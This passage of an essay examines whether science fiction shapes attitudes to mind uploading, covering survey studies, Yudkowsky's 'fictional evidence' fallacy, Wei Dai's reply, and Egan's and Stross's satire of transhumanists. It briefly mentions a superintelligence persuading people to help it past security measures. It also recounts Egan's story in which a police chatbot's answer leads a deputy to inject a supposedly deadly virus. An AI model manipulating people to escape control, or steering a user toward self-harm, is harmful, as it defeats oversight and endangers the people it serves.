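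The correlation can't support that wording, because some third factor might make people both read science fiction and approve of uploading. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people are comfortable with new technology, and that 60% of them read science fiction and 60% approve of uploading. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Suppose too that reading has no effect on approval, so readers and non-readers within each half approve at the same rate. Overall, 200 of the 400 readers approve (50%), compared with 200 of the 600 non-readers (33%). Laakasuo and colleagues tested many other explanations, including personality and styles of reasoning, but not a general liking for new technology.

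Two other studies make this explanation more plausible. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* found that people more interested in science fiction were also more willing to enhance their own minds. *The shallow of your smile*, a study of 303 people, found that those more familiar with science fiction were slightly more accepting of devices that alter a speaker's voice, an attitude they are unlikely to have picked up from Egan or Stross.

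Religious belief might also explain part of the link between reading science fiction and approving of uploading, if people who don't believe in an afterlife read more science fiction. In the 2023 survey of 1,007 people, average approval of uploading was 4.58 among those who believed in no afterlife and 3.91 among those who believed in one. The survey seems to be the same one that *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) used to show that manipulative people approve of uploading more, so the two papers don't count as separate samples. Laakasuo told Dolan (*The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, 2021) that the participants were more or less a random sample of native English speakers, not transhumanists. The results are therefore weak evidence about the extropians, who mostly liked both science fiction and uploading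 already.

The surveys also leave out most of what the novels are about. A high score for interest in science fiction could come from years of watching *Star Trek*. Participants who approved of the scientist in the story were approving of an upload in which nothing had gone wrong. He wakes up safely, so they never have to ask whether the copy is faithful, as the extropians did about Egan's jewel. Nobody owns his program or charges him for computing time. According to the 2023 paper, the researchers deliberately avoided a plot with two copies of the same mind.

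The 2018 paper traces the story to Moravec, and the 2023 paper cites Yudkowsky's work as the basis for its version. In the 2021 paper, Laakasuo thanks Kaj Sotala for the first version. Sotala, a LessWrong member, had replied to XiXiDu's reading list with links to his own science fiction, some of it about transhumanism. So the fiction whose influence is easiest to trace in these studies was written by transhumanists themselves, and it gave the psychologists the scene they showed to participants.

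An experiment could separate the effect of reading from the tastes of readers. Researchers could give half of a large group *Permutation City* and the other half a novel about something else, and ask everyone about uploading beforehand and again some months later. They would need to look at individual answers as well as the average, because some people might finish the book wanting to live in Elysium, its simulated world, while others, like Yudkowsky, might remember the character who programs himself to enjoy carving table legs.

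## Whether the stories should count as evidence: objections from readers and authors

Readers who change their minds about uploading because of *Permutation City* may be making a mistake. Egan invented Durham and his Copies, so nothing that happens to them is a fact about uploads. Yudkowsky, who had once called the novel required reading, became the best-known critic of readers who forget this. Egan and Stross later accused many of their own admirers of forgetting it too.

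### One future out of a million

*Generalization from fictional evidence*, a LessWrong glossary entry on the mistake of that name, traces the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. He made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). When he tried to discuss advanced AI, people kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films, but he thought they still relied on them instead of reasoning for themselves.

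A novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in its details, whereas a forecaster can give the stock market a 60% chance of rising and a 40% chance of falling. Yudkowsky parodied fiction written like a forecast with a space hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Novelists also choose what will entertain. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

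Twenty yes-or-no details are enough to distinguish about a million possible futures. Someone who asks whether a particular one will happen is already treating it as one of two possibilities, and has skipped nearly all the work of finding out which futures deserve attention.

Yudkowsky caught himself making a related mistake. In an argument about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. The extropians did much the same when they wondered whether MacLeod's Jovians had been short of metals.

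"The Cookie Monster" shows what the argument does to an upload danger. Suppose a reader finishes it worried that a real Gerry Reich will secretly run an office of uploads and reset them every night. With invented numbers, the chance of that might look like this:

| What has to happen | Chance, if everything above it has happened | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uploads a human this century | 20% | 20% |
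| The first owner keeps it secret | 10% | 2% |
| He uses the uploads as office staff | 30% | 0.6% |
| He resets them so that they never find out | 50% | 0.3% |

Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. A vaguer danger is much more probable. If there is a 20% chance that uploads will ever exist, and an 80% chance that somebody will then force one to work, the overall chance is 16%, more than fifty times that of the detailed story.

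Something is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Vinge would probably have written "The Cookie Monster" whether or not real owners of uploaded minds would behave like Reich, who resets his uploaded workers, so the story is probably not evidence that they would. The reasons to worry are that resets would be cheap and that unpaid workers would save their owner money, and both would be just as good if Vinge had never written the story.

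Counting stories doesn't give a reliable estimate of the risk either. Suppose 10% of plausible futures with uploads end in disaster, and writers are nine times as likely to choose one of those as a quiet one. Half of the published stories would then depict disasters, and a reader who treated them as a sample would overestimate the risk fivefold. The bias can also run the other way, since a reader who liked *Diaspora* might expect software societies to be peaceful. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore only against treating the novels as a reason to believe in the dangers or the hopes, and doesn't make either more or less likely.

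### What a story can do without being evidence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, answered Yudkowsky in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (Dai, 2010). He accepted that fiction provides little evidence but thought it could provide insight, mainly by showing readers possibilities they had never considered and ought to take seriously. A perfect reasoner would already have considered every possibility and so would not need fiction for this, but ordinary people have considered very few. Someone who has never imagined that a copy might want to be switched off is in effect giving that possibility a probability of zero, and can improve on that estimate without learning any new facts about the world.

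Dai listed insights from Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) that he said had greatly influenced his life. One apparently concerned better computer security as a defence against a superintelligence. The novel prompted the discussion, but Dai and a reader had to argue the point on other grounds. The reader replied that a thousand years of work by uploaded security experts would not be enough, because the machine could simply persuade people to help it.

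Another reader thought that in a sane world such ideas would come from serious analysis. Someone answered that most people would have had to wait a long time for it. With uploads, the analysis sometimes came first, as Hanson's did on mass-produced workers. But a story can still expose an assumption in the analysis. Hanson assumes that an original can judge whether a copy's life will be worth living, and Durham's Copies call that into question. Durham shows that someone could consent sincerely and still have no idea what his copy will want. He isn't evidence that real people would make the same mistake, but somebody would have to test the assumption before relying on it.

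This defence has a weakness, because a scene can read smoothly and still make no sense. Thousands of readers presumably accepted the scrambled states in Durham's experiments before Stepney pointed out the flaw.

One commenter on Dai's post named "The Cookie Monster" as a rare piece of science fiction that had taught them something valuable. Another, who had just reread it, asked what the lesson was, because none had stood out to them. One possible lesson is that resets let Reich break his promises without consequences. Readers can work through that reasoning on paper without having to trust Vinge.

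Novels can also help people imagine how a situation would feel. In *Snapshot 2014* (2014), an interview about a book of essays on uploading that he edited with Broderick, the philosopher Russell Blackford said that science fiction can bring out how events might affect people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called this "future empathy". But fiction can make a danger seem less likely as well as more likely. The same commenter had noticed that some listeners didn't take the danger seriously after a talk on self-replicating killing machines, which the novelist Fred Saberhagen called berserkers. The commenter suspected that mentioning a novel makes the whole argument sound like fiction.

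In 2025 readers made the same objection to Yudkowsky's own fiction. In a dialogue he had published, two robotic aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about the creatures on Earth, and one reader complained that Yudkowsky had arranged events to prove Klurl right. When someone defended the examples as real facts about Earth, a critic replied that prayers and lottery wins are real too, but a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery is not evidence that prayer works.

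### Egan and his admirers

Egan had been cautious about fiction long before this. He told O'Keeffe in 1998 that much science fiction was biased towards disaster, and that he wouldn't want anyone to ban animal organ transplants because of a best-seller about pig viruses. He claimed only to be "musing out loud".

Egan objected to transhumanists who, he thought, had lost track of this. Blackford (2009), in *On the baggage of transhumanism*, quotes a comment Egan left on his blog in 2008, calling the label "Transhumanist" "a useful filter to identify crackpots". Blackford agreed with the movement's basic idea that people may use technology to improve their bodies and minds. But he was sceptical about the Singularity himself, and he supported the World Transhumanist Association's decision to call itself Humanity+.

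Egan explained his view more fully in a 2009 interview with Blackford. He said that every science fiction writer glosses over some difficulties to make the technology work, which produces "SF-grade" ideas that break no obvious law of physics or logic. He thought many transhumanists assumed that any such idea they liked would prove practical, perhaps soon.

One person had emailed Greg Egan to say that it was criminal for intelligent people to work on anything except uploading, and that those who failed to speed it up would have blood on their hands. Egan called this stupendously naive. He said that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the upheaval could easily make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park".

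His correspondent had a point if uploading would work, reach everybody and save the person instead of leaving a copy behind. About 55 million people were dying every year, so more than half a billion would die during a ten-year delay, more than in all the wars of the twentieth century. But Egan accused transhumanists of skipping those three steps.

Egan's objection is mainly to the timetable. In 1998 he thought that learning to scan a brain might take fifty years even after computers were fast enough to run one. In another 2009 interview, with David Conyers, he said it would be absurd to imagine humanity flourishing for ten thousand years without becoming as robust as uploading would make it. He shared the hope but doubted that anyone alive would benefit. He also took the dangers to software minds seriously, as his regret about the Autoverse shows. His fiction had mostly left out the bloodshed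 he predicted. *Diaspora* opens nine centuries after most people moved into software, so he never had to describe how they settled the argument.

He was just as scathing about the idea of racing to build a kind superintelligent AI before somebody built an unkind one. He said Vinge had written enjoyable fiction about AI that repeatedly improves itself, but that people who thought such AI overwhelmingly likely in reality were waving their hands "at close to the speed of light". AI has since advanced much further than uploading, so this part of his scepticism has held up less well.

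### *Zendegi*

Egan put the quarrel into his novel *Zendegi* (2010). According to the Publishers Weekly review, Martin Seymour, an Australian journalist in Iran, learns that he may not live to raise his son, Javeed. He asks a scientist, Nasim Golestani, to make a software proxy of him that can guide the boy. Activists attack her for creating conscious beings and enslaving them.

The satire appears in minor scenes. A man named Nate Caplan introduces himself to Nasim by announcing his IQ, 160, and offers her half a million dollars to make him the first person she uploads. When she shuts the door on him, he shouts the address of his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, a post quoting a review of the novel, identifies this as a dig at *Overcoming Bias*, the blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky started.

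A billionaire called Churchland hopes for a digital resurrection, but he loses patience with the practical problems and considers funding the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project. The project plans to build an AI that will design a better AI, and so on, until a godlike being emerges within weeks or hours. According to the review, Churchland dies disappointed and the project turns five billion dollars into salaries and verbiage. *Greg Egan’s 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists* collects longer passages, in which the project is still promising results within five years, fifteen years later. Nasim wonders how to reach Caplan, whose view of the world comes from "tenth-rate science fiction".

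The reviewer found the mockery feeble, saying Egan was too nice for it and not a good enough mimic. The reviewer also found it ironic that Yudkowsky had called *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written. Some LessWrong readers were amused or even flattered. One was puzzled that Egan warned that brain-like AI could go horribly wrong but, in the same book, made fun of people who were already worried about AI going wrong.

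As that reader noticed, Martin's proxy is a mind that somebody makes for a purpose and that cannot leave, so Egan takes the old danger of ownership as seriously as ever while ridiculing the hope of rescue by a machine. But Egan also decided that the project would fail, so his novel is no better as evidence than one in which it succeeds. Readers who cheered the satire because it confirmed their opinion of Yudkowsky were committing the fallacy Yudkowsky had described.

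In 2011, commenting on the mathematical physicist John Baez's blog interview with Yudkowsky, Egan argued that Yudkowsky and Bostrom contrived probabilities for very unlikely scenarios until their own projects seemed more valuable than anything else. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion lives saves 10,000 on average. If the chance is one in a trillion, it saves a hundredth of a life, and nobody can measure which probability is right.

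This is a strong objection to anyone who relies on tiny probabilities. One LessWrong reader replied that the probability wasn't tiny, because a small yearly chance adds up. A 1% yearly risk comes to 63% over a century, if the years are independent. Another reader challenged Egan's belief that no mind can be fundamentally beyond human understanding. The reader said that even if Egan was right, software minds could think millions of times faster than people, coordinate better and copy themselves. These advantages make uploads dangerous in MacLeod's novels and in Hanson's and Shulman's essays.

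### "Death and the Gorgon"

Egan returned to the subject in "Death and the Gorgon", which *Asimov's* published in its January/February 2024 issue. Beth, a sheriff in Colorado, investigates a cave-in that has destroyed a vault of frozen heads. Many of the dead had won free places in a lottery that Optimized Giving, a charity devoted to humanity's far future, ran for the terminally ill. The winners turn out to have earned their places by committing murders for organised crime.

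In a long review on LessWrong, one reader recognised Optimized Giving as a caricature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, and of the rationalists around LessWrong. The reviewer, who admitted belonging to the group, thought it deserved satire and liked the story, but complained that Egan dismissed its ideas without answering them. He has Beth's side mock people who worry about simulations and superintelligent AI for believing things out of science fiction, but a claim isn't false just because it appeared in fiction first.

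This is Yudkowsky's argument in reverse, since a story that gives no reason to believe in a danger also gives no reason to disbelieve in it. The reviewer also pointed out that the citizens of *Diaspora* could surely have destroyed the fleshers if they had wanted to. That doesn't prove that real software minds would be dangerous, but it makes it harder for Egan to treat the idea as silly.

The reviewer considered one of Beth's arguments substantial. She compares people who think they control the happiness of the next trillion years to a child who hopes to break the laws of relativity by twirling a rope millions of miles long. The size of the future, she argues, doesn't give anyone today a way to steer it. Her argument counts against the hope of managing the far future, and against some donations, but a danger can be real even when nobody has any idea how to prevent it.

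The story's most useful thought experiment involves Beth's deputy, Ken, who treats a police chatbot called Sherlock as a friend. Ken goes undercover as a recruit to the charity, and his handler gives him a syringe that supposedly contains a deadly virus. He asks Sherlock what the man he is impersonating would do. Sherlock answers that the man would think it over and then take the injection, so Ken takes it. Commenters disagreed about whether a real chatbot would let this happen. One expected a good model to warn him, and another thought it would depend on whether he had asked for advice or for a prediction. Anyone can test this by putting both questions to a real model, but nobody can yet ask an upload whether it wants to be switched off.

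Readers also wondered why Egan disliked them so much when they agreed with him on so many things. One blamed the narcissism of small differences. When a Twitter user found it funny that the LessWrong crowd liked his books, Egan replied that some in that crowd still liked the "early, funny ones", written before there was a cult to mock.

### Stross tests his own ideas to destruction

Stross's targets included his own earlier work. *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), which he wrote with Cory Doctorow, is a comedy set after the Singularity, when most of humanity has moved into a cloud of computers. Its hero, Huw, distrusts technology but ends up there too, with a remote control for adjusting his emotions and intellect. In an online discussion that September, Stross said the book was very much about taking ideas he had treated "rather less critically" in *Accelerando* and testing them to destruction.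 He had written *Accelerando* between 1998 and 2004 and the new book between 2003 and 2011, and he told readers they could follow his change of mind by reading the two in order.

He said the change had happened gradually over years. He came to see that extropian and Singularity beliefs had the same structure as millenarian Christianity, "minus the personality cult of Jesus". Both held that the present world would soon end and a perfect one would begin. He then looked into the ideas' origins and found that they had actual Christian roots.

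Like MacLeod's joke about the Rapture, the comparison can't show whether the belief is true, but it gives believers a reason to check whether they would find the evidence convincing if they weren't hoping to live forever. The same check applies to fear, because millenarian Christians expect damnation as well as paradise. A reader who is certain that superhuman minds will soon destroy everyone should be as suspicious of that certainty as one who is certain they will save everyone. The comparison hardly affects the smaller dangers, such as an owner who won't pay an upload or let it go, because they don't depend on the world ending.

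Doctorow was gentler. He was still enthusiastic about transcending human limits through technology, but had realised that his enthusiasm was somewhat religious, and he wanted to be funny about something he took seriously. When the writer R. U. Sirius said he had expected a more savage book, Stross replied that it was hard to savage today's dreamers in a setting where their dreams had already come true. Satire of this kind is limited because Doctorow and Stross had to grant that the Singularity would happen in order to make fun of life after it.

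Stross had already made a more direct case in a 2011 essay on his blog. He argued that people would want AI to do useful work and would have little reason to build AI with wishes of its own. He didn't claim uploading was impossible, but he expected it to cause a religious conflict fiercer than the one over abortion, because it would challenge belief in an immortal soul. Like Egan's prediction of bloodshed, this makes an easy transition seem less likely and adds another danger.

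By 2023 Stross was more worried about what powerful readers did with the genre. He gave a talk named after an online joke in which a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from a classic novel called *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. He argued that writers like him are entertainers who give audiences what earlier science fiction has taught them to expect, and that rich technologists who grew up on such books were mistaking them for plans. In 2026 he was still correcting readers who took *Accelerando* for an optimistic book.

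His complaint complicates Yudkowsky's argument, which works because a novelist's choices normally have no connection with what will happen. But if an entrepreneur sets out to build something from a novel, the novel is some evidence of what the entrepreneur will try to do. It still isn't evidence of whether the thing will work, or what it will be like for the people inside.
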